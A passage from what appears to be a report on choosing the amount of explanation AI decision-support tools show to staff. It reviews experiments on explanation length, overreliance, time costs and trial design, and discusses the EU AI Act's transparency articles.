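*Explanations that backfire* (Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado, 2022) compared four levels of explanation: none, opaque, simple and detailed. The 573 participants judged these for two uses of AI, deciding which patients to treat first and predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. Opaque explanations reduced trust and understanding, as the researchers predicted. To their surprise, simple explanations had a stronger effect on both than detailed ones. The level of explanation did not affect how fair people thought the AI was.

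Ferguson and colleagues discuss overload as a possible reason. However, participants judged explanations, and the experiment did not test whether simple ones led to better decisions. The results might be useful to an organisation that wants patients to accept a triage system, but they are less useful for deciding what to show a nurse who has to catch the system's mistakes.

An explanation that people find hard to understand can still help them. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each, with one of several kinds of explanation or none. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy even though people found them less understandable. When the model was right, they also increased reliance on it and reduced cognitive load. A lender that chose the explanation its staff found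 clearest might therefore have rejected a useful one.

### Longer answers from language models

Length matters more with language models, because they can produce a page of explanation as easily as a line. A long answer can also persuade people without containing better reasons. The best evidence for this is *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), in which Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. Longer explanations increased people's confidence in the answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate, which widened the gap between how reliable people thought the model was and how reliable it actually was.

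A small experiment found a more complicated pattern than confidence simply making people less likely to catch mistakes. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 people, most of whom regularly made decisions at work, 15 critical-thinking questions with answers written by GPT-5. Each answer had step-by-step reasoning followed by a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers had put an error in the conclusion of seven answers and left the reasoning unchanged. The table gives their statistical model's estimates.

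| Length of answer | Correct answers that people accepted | Wrong answers that people caught | 95% interval for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Medium | 81% | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Long | 80% | 31% | 17% to 49% |

Guessing would have caught half of the wrong answers, so people who read short or long answers were mostly accepting the model's conclusions. Short answers may have given them too little reasoning to compare with the conclusion. Readers of long answers may have been tired or impressed by the time they reached the conclusion. Some participants did notice that the reasoning and the conclusion didn't match, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

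The advantage of medium length could easily be due to chance, though. The researchers sorted the answers into three groups by word count instead of writing the same answer at three lengths. With only seven wrong answers spread across the groups, one or two obvious errors could have produced the whole pattern. Friedman and colleagues also could not separate the effects of length and reading time. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, so even the "long" ones were shorter than many chatbot replies.

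In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 everyday conversations about money and health that people had with ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025. To find signs of difficulty, they looked for users who repeated or reworded an earlier request, or who asked for clarification because the model's reply was confusing.

Longer replies went with fewer repeated requests. The estimates imply that an extra 100 words per reply lowered the odds of a repeat by about a quarter. But the effect of length also depended on what the words were like:

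- In shorter replies, a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests. This advantage shrank as replies got longer, and in conversations about money it disappeared at around 600 words.
- In conversations about money, longer replies went with fewer requests for clarification when the text was light on content, and with more when it was dense. The two lines crossed at about 150 to 200 words.
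- Replies with short words and sentences, which standard formulas rate as easy to read, went with more requests for clarification when they were long.

The purpose of the conversation also mattered. The odds that people asked for clarification were about 2.6 times as high when they were trying to learn about finance as when they weren't, but a quarter lower when they were looking up a simple fact. Learning how interest rates work requires connecting several unfamiliar ideas, which looking up a current rate does not.

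Wang and colleagues warn that the word counts where the lines cross are not general thresholds. The findings are also correlations, and people who ask harder questions may get different kinds of reply. More importantly for a decision maker, the two signs can't show when a long, wrong answer has persuaded someone. That person has no reason to repeat the question or ask what the model meant, so the conversation would look like a success.

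### Time spent reading

Reading an explanation takes time even if it has no effect on the decision. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so 150 words take about 38 seconds. In the earlier invoice example, coding a bill took 60 seconds from scratch and an average of 13 seconds with the model, including corrections. If the clerk also read a 150-word explanation for every invoice, the average would rise to 51 seconds, and the model would save 9 seconds per invoice instead of 47. For a tumour grade that determines a patient's treatment, the same 38 seconds would be worth spending for even a slight improvement in accuracy.

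In practice, the clerk would probably stop reading the explanations after the first few dozen. The explanations would then waste little time but also do little good, and a manager who assumed staff were reading them would overestimate how carefully anyone was checking the model.

Explanations can also save time. The students in Herm's study were about twice as fast when they could see which regions of the image mattered, because they didn't have to search all of it. How much time an explanation adds or saves depends on its length and on how much of the person's work it replaces.

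### When more information helped

Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, found almost the opposite of overload. It varied how much loan officers knew about each applicant, whether they worked with a model, and whether the model's output came with an explanation. Officers saw either 12 facts, such as income and home ownership, or those 12 plus another 60, including online shopping habits, phone use and how often the applicant went to shopping malls.

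According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together*, the company's default rate, the share of loans that borrowers fail to repay, was nearly 12.8% before the model arrived. The rates with the larger set of facts were:

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Loan officers alone | 10.6% |
| Model alone | 5.2% |
| Loan officers with the model and its explanations | 3.1% |

This is synergy, and the benefit was greater when officers had more information. Help from the model and its explanations lowered the default rate by 2.5 percentage points when officers had 12 facts, and by 7.5 points when they had all 72. Lu and Zhang think the combination of a demanding case and the model's explanation moved officers from quick, intuitive judgement to slower, more deliberate thinking. Officers also corrected some of the model's bias against women, which arose because the model treated online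 gaming, a mostly male activity, as a sign of creditworthiness.

The comparison in the table combines the model's advice with its explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations added. The default rate also counts only loans the company made, so officers could have lowered it just by approving fewer people, and it doesn't measure how they were thinking. Still, if 72 facts and an explanation had overloaded the officers, it would be hard to explain why they did better than the model alone.

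Explanations from language models can also help people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with law school admission questions, which Bansal and colleagues also used.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
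| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations did best in both columns, so they would have been the most accurate group however often the model was wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, explanations helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that a good written argument about a logic question gives readers steps they can check against the question. Even with the language model's explanations, people failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

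### A theory that still needs human data

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, try to explain why the same explanation can help at one moment and harm at another. They propose that reading explanations makes people question their own judgement, which uses up mental resources and weakens their sense of control. In their account, people disengage once that sense of control falls below a certain level.

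In the theory, a person's sense of control grows or shrinks at an average rate of

*μ*(*I*) = *μ*₀ − *βI* − *γI*²

where *I* is the amount of explanation, *μ*₀ is how fast control builds up without any, and *β* and *γ* set how quickly explanation drains it. With the values that Margondai and Mouloua chose (0.10, 0.05 and 0.01), control grows when *I* is below 1.53 and shrinks when it is above. People with more working memory can go on for longer before they disengage. The best policy is then to explain more while people are fresh and less when they are worn out.

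The only test so far is a computer simulation, in which this flexible policy achieved a decision quality of 7.8, compared with 6.4 for giving as much explanation as possible and 4.1 for giving none. But the equations determined how the simulated people behaved, so the results show that the calculations are consistent and provide no evidence about actual readers.

The inverted U, in which quality rises with explanation and then falls, was also an assumption. Margondai and Mouloua chose their settings to reproduce it, and their formula for decision quality has that shape built in. With the settings they list, the formula peaks at an explanation level of about 3.5, but they report a best level of 2, so neither number should guide screen design. The physician accuracy figures they cite as part of their evidence for the pattern match Herm's, so they don't count as a second finding. Margondai and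 Mouloua are now testing the predictions on people.

People plausibly tolerate less explanation as a shift goes on, and an organisation could check this by comparing decisions made early and late in the day. Until someone has tested it, there is little reason to pay for software that monitors how tired people are and adjusts the explanations they see.

### Why there is no universal limit

The evidence doesn't support a fixed limit on explanation, such as five features or 100 words. Showing people two numbers was enough to make them worse at catching a mispriced apartment, while loan officers did well with 72 facts plus explanations. The number of items can't account for both results. The participants pricing apartments were members of the public who had to notice one odd layout, whereas the loan officers were professionals, and the extra facts gave them new information about the applicant.

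Word counts have the same problem. In real conversations, the crossing point was about 150 to 200 words for one sign of difficulty and 600 for another, even though the topic was money in both cases. A hundred words that quote the relevant clause of a contract may take less effort to read than thirty that introduce two new concepts.

The best amount of explanation also depends on whether staff tend to rely on the model too little or too much. A longer explanation that raises their confidence in the model might reduce underreliance, but it would make overreliance worse.

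Finally, how much explanation a reader needs depends on their experience. Wang and colleagues cite teaching research in which guidance that helped beginners became redundant or even harmful for people who knew the subject. A trainee pathologist may need a sentence on why each marked cell counts as dividing, but reading it would only slow down a senior colleague who can see why at a glance. After a few hundred slides, the trainee may not need the sentence either.

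## Setting the amount of explanation

Since no fixed limit suits every task and reader, an organisation has to set the amount of explanation for each task. It can do so in four steps:

1. Name the action that the explanation should change.
2. Show the least that could change it.
3. Put the rest behind a button, for people who ask.
4. Add something to the main screen only if a test shows that it improves decisions enough to justify the time.

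In invoice coding, the explanation should help a clerk correct a wrong account before the payment goes out. A clerk will do that on noticing that the bill doesn't match the purchase order, so the shortest explanation that could work is the corresponding line of the order. Similar past invoices and the model's reasons for choosing the account can go behind a button. An item doesn't belong on the screen if nobody can say what a clerk would do differently after seeing it.

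The fourth step requires evidence that an added feature helps, because features that sound helpful often aren't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Added explanations and other features improved this in seven experiments, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six.

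### The time budget

Suppose an employee handles 200 cases a day, and a longer explanation takes 40 seconds to read instead of 5. The extra 35 seconds per case add up to 1.9 hours a day. At $60 an hour, the extra time costs $0.58 a case. If an error costs $100, the longer explanation has to prevent at least one error in every 171 cases to pay for itself.

For other figures, let *s* be the extra seconds per case, *w* the hourly cost of the person's time and *L* the cost of an error. The longer version pays if it lowers the error rate by more than

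*s* × *w* / (3,600 × *L*)

This is the deferral rule's *k*/*L* again, with reading time as the cost. With the same 35 seconds and $60 an hour, the threshold depends on the cost of an error:

| Cost of an error | Errors the longer version must prevent | Required fall in the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 17 cases | 5.8 percentage points |
| $100 | 1 in 171 cases | 0.58 points |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,714 cases | 0.058 points |

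The improvement required in the first row is often impossible. If staff make mistakes in only 2% of cases with the short version, no explanation can lower their error rate by 5.8 points. The improvement in the second row is harder to achieve than it looks. By the earlier estimate, adding an explanation to a prediction produces about one extra right answer in 220 decisions. If an error costs $100, that is worth $0.45 a case, less than the $0.58 it costs to read the explanation.

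This calculation uses the net number of errors prevented. An explanation that prevents three mistakes but convinces people to make two others has a net effect of one mistake prevented. The number of seconds an explanation takes should come from timing staff at work rather than counting words.

The extra time may also cause delays that wages don't account for. Someone who handles 200 cases in eight hours spends 144 seconds on each. If each case takes another 35 seconds, the same person finishes about 161, and the other 39 wait until the next day.

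### Fewer features and simpler charts

The usual way to shorten an explanation is to cut the number of features it shows. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, measured what this saves and what it loses, using models that estimate house prices from up to 12 features. They compared three displays:

- A sparse linear model drops the least useful features and gives each of the others a single weight.
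- A generalised additive model (GAM) draws a curve for each feature, showing how the estimated price changes as the feature changes. It is usually more accurate, because many effects aren't straight lines.
- COGAM, their own design, keeps a few smoothed curves where the shape matters most, and reduces the other features to weights or removes them.

The researchers estimated the load of a display by counting visual chunks. A curve that only rises is one chunk, and each point where it turns from rising to falling, or back, adds another. They then timed 305 people studying a display they knew they would have to remember. Each section of a curve was associated with about 4% more reading time, and each single weight with about 5%. A typical curve had three or four sections, so it took noticeably longer to read than a weight. The equation explained only about a third of the variation in reading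 time. It can be used to estimate which of two charts is heavier, but it poorly predicts how long a particular person will take.

In the main experiment, 398 other people each studied one of the displays. Those given COGAM read it as quickly and remembered it as well as those given the sparse model, and did better on both counts than those given the full set of curves. On what-if questions, such as how much the price would change if a feature rose from one value to another, people with the full curves did best, those with the sparse model did worst, and those with COGAM were in between. All three groups rated their mental effort the same, so a survey alone would not have revealed the differences in reading time and memory.

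The first step of the procedure therefore determines how far to simplify. A loan officer who only has to notice that an applicant's income counted against them needs a single weight, but one who tells applicants how much more income would change the result needs the curve.

Abdul and colleagues chose a version of COGAM that was nearly as accurate as the full curves and nearly as simple as the sparse model. In their simulations on four datasets, such a version didn't always exist, and simplifying the display sometimes made it less accurate. They also tested how well people understood the model, but understanding it better doesn't guarantee better decisions about houses.

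The best form of explanation also depends on the data. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict a model's output for wines or mushrooms. Weights helped more with the wines, where the features had roughly linear effects, and if-then rules helped more with the mushrooms, where they didn't. People found rules harder to apply from memory than when they could see them. An organisation that explains its model only once, when training staff, should probably use weights if they suit the data.

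Cutting features from an explanation can do harm that doesn't show up in average cases, because a feature that seldom matters may be the one that reveals a mistake. A lender's screen could leave out the length of the loan for ordinary applications and show it when an applicant asks for forty years. *Incremental XAI* (2024) argues that simplifying each explanation separately ignores people's ability to build up knowledge over time. A reader who already knows how the model treats typical cases may need to see only how an unusual case differs.

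### Detail on request and partial explanations

Moving detail behind a button keeps it available without making everyone read it. Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker, who call this progressive disclosure, tested people's reactions to a program that estimated the mood of a piece of writing and could highlight the words behind its estimate. People expected the version with highlights to work better, but changed their minds after using it. The highlights helped them understand how the program worked, but also exposed its errors. Springer and Whittaker recommended starting with simplified feedback and giving more detail when users want it.

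Their simplified feedback is appealing partly because it hides errors. That may suit a personal app, but a pathologist has to catch errors. For a decision maker, the first layer should show whatever is most likely to reveal a mistake, and background, such as how the model works in general, can go behind the button.

People may not open an explanation that sits behind a button. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, gave 91 people buttons that opened evidence for and against an answer. Only 63% opened the evidence for all four of their decisions, even though accurate answers earned them more money. An organisation can log these clicks. If staff open an item in almost every case, it may belong on the main screen, and if they never open it, the organisation can delete it. But a click doesn't show that anyone read the text, and the person who most needs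 the detail may be too sure of the answer to ask for it.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* proposes reducing overreliance with partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning for the reader to finish. For a legal brief, a model could show the passage it relies on from an earlier case and let the lawyer decide whether it supports the argument. A finished paragraph stating that it does would be easier to accept without thinking. However, the partial version takes the lawyer longer, and a trainee may be unable to finish the reasoning. The screen should make clear that something is missing, because people who mistake a fragment for the whole explanation will misunderstand the model.

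### Explaining only the disputed cases

The longer explanation could appear only when the person and the model disagree. If 30 of the 200 daily cases are disputed, an extra 35 seconds on each takes 17.5 minutes a day instead of 1.9 hours. It still has to prevent one $100 error in every 171 cases where it appears, but this is easier because errors should be more common among disputed cases.

How many errors it can reach depends on where they fall, and the counts from the two medical studies described earlier differ sharply:

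| Study | Share of readings that were disputed | Share of final errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 33% | 74% |
| Bowel videos | 24% | 38% |

On the knee scans, explaining a third of the readings would have covered three-quarters of the mistakes. On the bowel videos, most of the mistakes were on readings where the doctor and the model were both wrong from the start. An explanation that appears only after a disagreement can't help with those, and its absence could even reassure the doctor. Before building the feature, a team can run a pilot to count how many mistakes are of this kind.

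The other possible trigger is the model's confidence. Using it doesn't require the person to answer first, but the evidence for it is mixed. Bansal and colleagues showed people counter-evidence when confidence was low, and this didn't improve accuracy. Kornowicz describes a more encouraging 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which the system always gave an explanation but recommended an answer only when the model was likely to be right. People thought more independently and relied less on wrong advice.

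### Asking for the person's judgement first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept the model's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested three of these on 199 people, who had to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In one, people made their own choice before seeing the model's. In another, they had to wait for the model's suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they requested it.

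These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations but did not improve overall accuracy. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. An organisation that surveyed its staff would probably remove these designs, and keeping them might do little for the people who think least about the model's advice.

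Answering first also doesn't ensure that people will keep a correct answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with a model's suggestion. They gave up their answer 46% of the time when they had been right and the model was wrong, and corrected it 42% of the time when they had been wrong and the model was right.

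Participants then saw the suggestion again with one of several additions. Accuracy rose significantly for those who saw confidence levels, but not for those who had to enter their own view or answer questions from the model, which were meant to make them think harder. Each version had only 18 participants, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

Asking for the person's answer first also eliminates most of the time a model could save, because the person does the whole task every time. An invoice that takes 60 seconds to code from scratch would take 60 seconds plus the time to compare the two answers. Asking first makes more sense for tumour grading, where the pathologist has to examine the slide anyway. The first answers also provide the same data as a pilot.

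### Evidence instead of a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that models should stop recommending answers in difficult decisions. In his framework, evaluative AI, the system lists the most plausible options and gives evidence for and against each. A doctor might learn that diseases A and C are the most likely, choose to look into C first, and see which test results support it and which don't. Miller argues that people already decide by narrowing the options and weighing what remains, and that a recommendation interrupts this process and encourages them to look for reasons to agree. He intended the framework for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes.

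Kornowicz tested one part of Miller's proposal, the evidence for and against. The 375 participants, all in Germany, saw 20 facts, such as age, education and working hours, about each of four people and estimated how likely each was to earn more than the median income. Some participants had no help, and the others had a model's estimate, evidence for and against, or both. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, participants had no estimate from the model and opened the evidence themselves.

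The score was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for above the median, 0 for below), averaged over the four people. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

| What people had | Average score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
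| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that evidence on request lowered them. The differences in time were clearer. People with evidence on request took about 10 seconds longer than people with a bare recommendation, with no measurable gain. Ratings of mental effort didn't differ significantly.

Removing the recommendation didn't clearly make people reason more for themselves, either. When explaining their decisions, people with no help mentioned three of the facts on average, while those with evidence on request mentioned 1.6. The second group may have let the model weigh the facts for them, which is what Miller wanted to avoid.

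This was a hard test for the framework. The model scored 0.178, not much better than people alone, so its evidence could add little. Participants had no special knowledge of the incomes they were judging, and each made only four decisions, with only two options in each. An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues (2024) found that evidence for several options did improve decisions, without taking more time. Their participants used six facts to sort house prices into low, medium and high, and some of the evidence was on the screen from the start.

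An organisation could reasonably try evaluative AI where staff have several options to compare and know enough to judge the evidence, as in diagnosis. There is little reason to use it for invoices, because the clerk can get the answer from the purchase order and evaluative AI would slow them down.

### Adjusting for expertise, time pressure and stakes

The experiments provide little evidence about experts, because 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The novices were often screened, too. In the main COGAM experiment, only 398 of the 1,858 people who tried to take part passed the chart-reading test. Staff without that skill may need a written sentence instead of the curve the researchers drew. For experienced staff, a sensible starting point is the shortest explanation, with more detail on request.

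Trainees need more explanation, but possibly without the model's recommendation. Kornowicz cites a 2022 experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who saw an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more. A hospital could show a trainee pathologist the marked cells and withhold the model's grade until the trainee has given their own.

Time pressure changes which kind of help works best. In a 2024 experiment with logic puzzles, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues found that people used the same kinds of AI assistance differently when they were short of time. How much a person tended to overrely on the AI also predicted which kinds they used well. A design that worked in a test without time pressure may therefore fail in a busy emergency department. When time is short, staff should already know the model's general weaknesses from training, so that the screen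 needs to show only what they can check about the patient.

Higher stakes justify more reading time (see the table of error costs), but they don't guarantee that people will read. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus made people check more. But when Kornowicz offered up to £6 for four estimates, a generous sum for an online study, more than a third of participants with buttons still skipped some of the evidence. When an error would be serious, a required check, such as confirming that the marked cells are dividing, is safer than a long text that staff can scroll past. If extra text persuades people to accept wrong answers, it does more harm when the stakes are higher.

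For the three tasks scored earlier, the procedure might lead to these first versions, which each organisation would then test:

| | Invoice coding | Tumour grading | Legal brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action to change | Correct the account before payment | Recount the cells or ask a colleague | Replace a case that doesn't support the point |
| Main screen | Matching line of the purchase order | Dividing cells, marked and counted | The passage the argument relies on |
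| On request | Similar past invoices | Similar slides with agreed grades | The full judgment and other relevant cases |
| Person answers first? | No | Yes | Only when choosing the main argument |
| When to show more | Unusually large bills | The two grades differ | A later court has criticised the case |

### What the law requires

The law requires some explanations whether or not they improve accuracy. The three most relevant articles of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness and many that form part of medical devices.

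- Article 13 covers the provider, the company that supplies the system. The system has to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it properly. It has to come with instructions that describe, among other things, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may be unsafe.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
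- Article 86 covers the person affected by a decision. If a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for an explanation. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself.

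In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management. Providers therefore have no finished standard for how much transparency is enough.

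It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86. The amending regulation didn't change it, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is therefore doubtful that a refused loan applicant can already rely on Article 86. The article covers only Annex III uses, so it doesn't apply to a tumour-grading system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

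None of the three articles requires a long explanation on the decision maker's screen. Staff can read the Article 13 instructions in training instead of with every case. If anything, Article 14 is a reason to avoid unnecessary length, since text that makes people more confident but no more accurate encourages the overreliance they are supposed to guard against.

The loan officer needs something quick to check before deciding, such as a payslip that doesn't match the income the model used, while the applicant needs a faithful, plain-language account of the decision afterwards. Suppose the bank's officers decide 200 applications a day and two refused applicants ask why. Answering them at ten minutes each would take 20 minutes, whereas reading a long explanation of every application would take 1.9 hours.

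To answer those two applicants, the bank has to record, for every decision, the model's output and version, what the officer saw, and why the officer agreed or disagreed. A description of the model alone wouldn't be enough, because Article 86 covers the main elements of the decision, which may include the officer's own reasons.

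## Testing the arrangement and watching it in use

A system that works elsewhere can fail with a particular group of staff, so each organisation has to test it with its own staff. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. Across 44 randomised trials, such software raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, from 36.7% to 44.7%. But when Stanford's outpatient endoscopy unit tried one of these systems for three months, the rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without, and the unit did not keep it.

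### A trial with five arms

A full trial compares five arrangements: the person alone, the model alone, and the person given the model's prediction with no explanation, a short explanation, or a full explanation.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Person alone and model alone | Which of them does a pair have to beat? |
| Person alone and prediction only | Does the prediction help (augmentation)? |
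| An assisted arm and the better of person or model alone | Is the pair worth having if either could decide alone (synergy)? |
| Prediction only and short explanation | Does an explanation add anything to the prediction? |
| Short and full explanation | Does the extra detail help, or does it cause overload? |

The organisation should choose its main comparison before the trial starts. Even if the arms didn't differ, comparing all ten pairs would produce at least one "significant" difference more than a quarter of the time.

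The model-alone arm needs no staff, because the organisation can run the model on the cases. Each person should ideally work in only one of the other four arms, since someone who has read fifty full explanations can't forget what they learned about the model. If there are too few staff for that, each person can work in several arms in random order, with different cases in each.

The trial should also show the prediction at the same point in the task as the real system would. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer first and then revise it after seeing the advice. This order shows who changed their mind, but it also makes people think before they see the advice, which a clerk at work may never do.

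Finally, the trial needs enough cases that the model gets wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, a set of 30 cases will contain only one or two errors. The organisation can add more cases with errors, but it should tell staff how accurate the model is on the trial cases, and then recalculate the result using the model's error rate at work. Suppose people are right on 90% of the cases the model gets right and 40% of the cases it gets wrong. They would score 80% in a trial where the model errs on one case in five, but 87.5% at work, where it errs on one in twenty. The 87.5% is still approximate, because people may check a model more carefully when it often makes mistakes.

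### Measures and their faults

| Measure | What it can show | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, split by whether the model was right | Overreliance and underreliance separately | There may be few wrong outputs to compare |
| Time per case | Whether an explanation costs or saves time | A short time can mean skill or a skipped check |
| NASA-TLX questionnaire | How demanding people found the work | People answer from memory, and a total can hide opposite changes |
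| Secondary task | How much attention the main task leaves free | The extra task can disrupt the main one |
| Self-reported understanding | Whether people feel they can follow the explanation | The feeling can grow while performance falls |

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the most common workload questionnaire. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed it at a NASA research centre in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference, a leading venue for research on how people use computers, included it. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* describes two ways of scoring the answers. The raw version takes a plain average of the six ratings, while the weighted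 version gives more weight to the factors that people say contributed most to their workload.

Suppose a full explanation raises the NASA-TLX rating for mental demand from 40 to 70 out of 100 but lowers frustration from 60 to 30. The raw average stays the same, even though the work has become much more demanding and much less frustrating. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites critics who make the same point about combined scores and add that the questionnaire wasn't designed for studies of computer interfaces. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) found severe problems in how researchers apply it. An organisation that uses the questionnaire should report the six ratings separately. It also shouldn't rely on the questionnaire alone to detect overload, since effort ratings did not differ clearly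 between the displays in the COGAM experiment.

Evaluators can measure workload without asking people about it by giving them a secondary task. A clerk might code invoices while pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. If the clerk responds more slowly to the tones when the full explanation is on the screen, the explanation is probably taking up more attention. This is reasonable in a trial with old invoices, but not while a pathologist is grading a real patient's tumour.

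Self-reports can be wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its size. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and the people in Cau and Spano's experiment made better decisions with explanations they found harder to understand. Trust ratings have a similar weakness. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have to. A better test of understanding is to show staff ten new cases and ask which ones the model will get wrong.

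### How many people a trial needs

The number of decisions needed depends mostly on the size of the improvement the trial has to detect. To compare two arms with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each arm needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent decisions. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists. For a rise from 80% to 83%, *n* is about 2,600.

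Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because careful people tend to be right more often than careless ones. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. If each person makes *m* decisions, the trial needs more decisions than it would if they were independent, by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × the correlation. With 30 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.45, so each arm needs about 6,400 decisions from 215 people.

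Asking each person to judge more cases helps less than one might expect:

| Decisions per person | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 381 |
| 30 | 215 |
| 100 | 157 |
| 300 | 140 |

With a correlation of 0.05, the total would be at least about 130 people, however many cases each person handled. The four arms that involve staff would need 860 people making 30 decisions each, which is more people than most departments employ.

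An organisation can run a smaller trial by designing it to detect only improvements large enough to be worthwhile. In the earlier time-budget example, a longer explanation had to lower the error rate by 5.8 percentage points to pay for itself when an error cost $10. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85.8% takes 54 people per arm. The organisation can also drop arms. For example, a hospital that must have a pathologist grade every tumour, and already knows that the prediction is useful, could test only the prediction with a short explanation against the prediction alone.

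Overreliance needs its own sample-size calculation because it is measured only on cases where the model is wrong. If the model is wrong on six of each person's 30 cases, a study needs about 81 people per arm to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors that people catch. Each person should also get a different random selection from a large pool of cases, because if everyone judges the same six errors, the result may depend on how obvious those six are.

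### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Using published experiments costs less than running a trial, but they often leave out things that affect decisions at work. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that many of them don't support their own conclusions about human error. To judge whether people decided badly, researchers have to give them enough information to work out the best decision. That means telling them their options, how each result will be scored, and enough about the cases and the model to estimate how likely each outcome is.

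One of their examples is an experiment in which people use a model's predictions to decide whether to book flights. In one version, booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is delayed. Not booking loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and earns 80 cents if it is delayed. With these payoffs, booking is better only when the chance of a delay is below 36%. If the model predicts an on-time flight and is 60% likely to be right, the chance of a delay is 40%, so a sensible person won't book. A researcher who scored only agreement with the model would count that as underreliance if the flight then left on time. A participant who didn't know the payoffs couldn't work out the right choice.

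Hullman and colleagues checked 46 published experiments on decisions made with a model's help. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants in at least some conditions enough information to identify the best decision. In 14, participants' pay did not depend on how well they did.

This criticism doesn't invalidate every result. If researchers assign people to two displays at random and one group gets more right answers, the display caused the difference, but this doesn't show that the other group was biased or careless. An organisation running its own trial should tell staff how common each outcome is, how accurate the model is and how serious each kind of mistake is. It should then compare their results with the best score anyone could achieve from the information on the screen. If that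 is 88%, staff who score 83% are five points short of what is possible, not 17.

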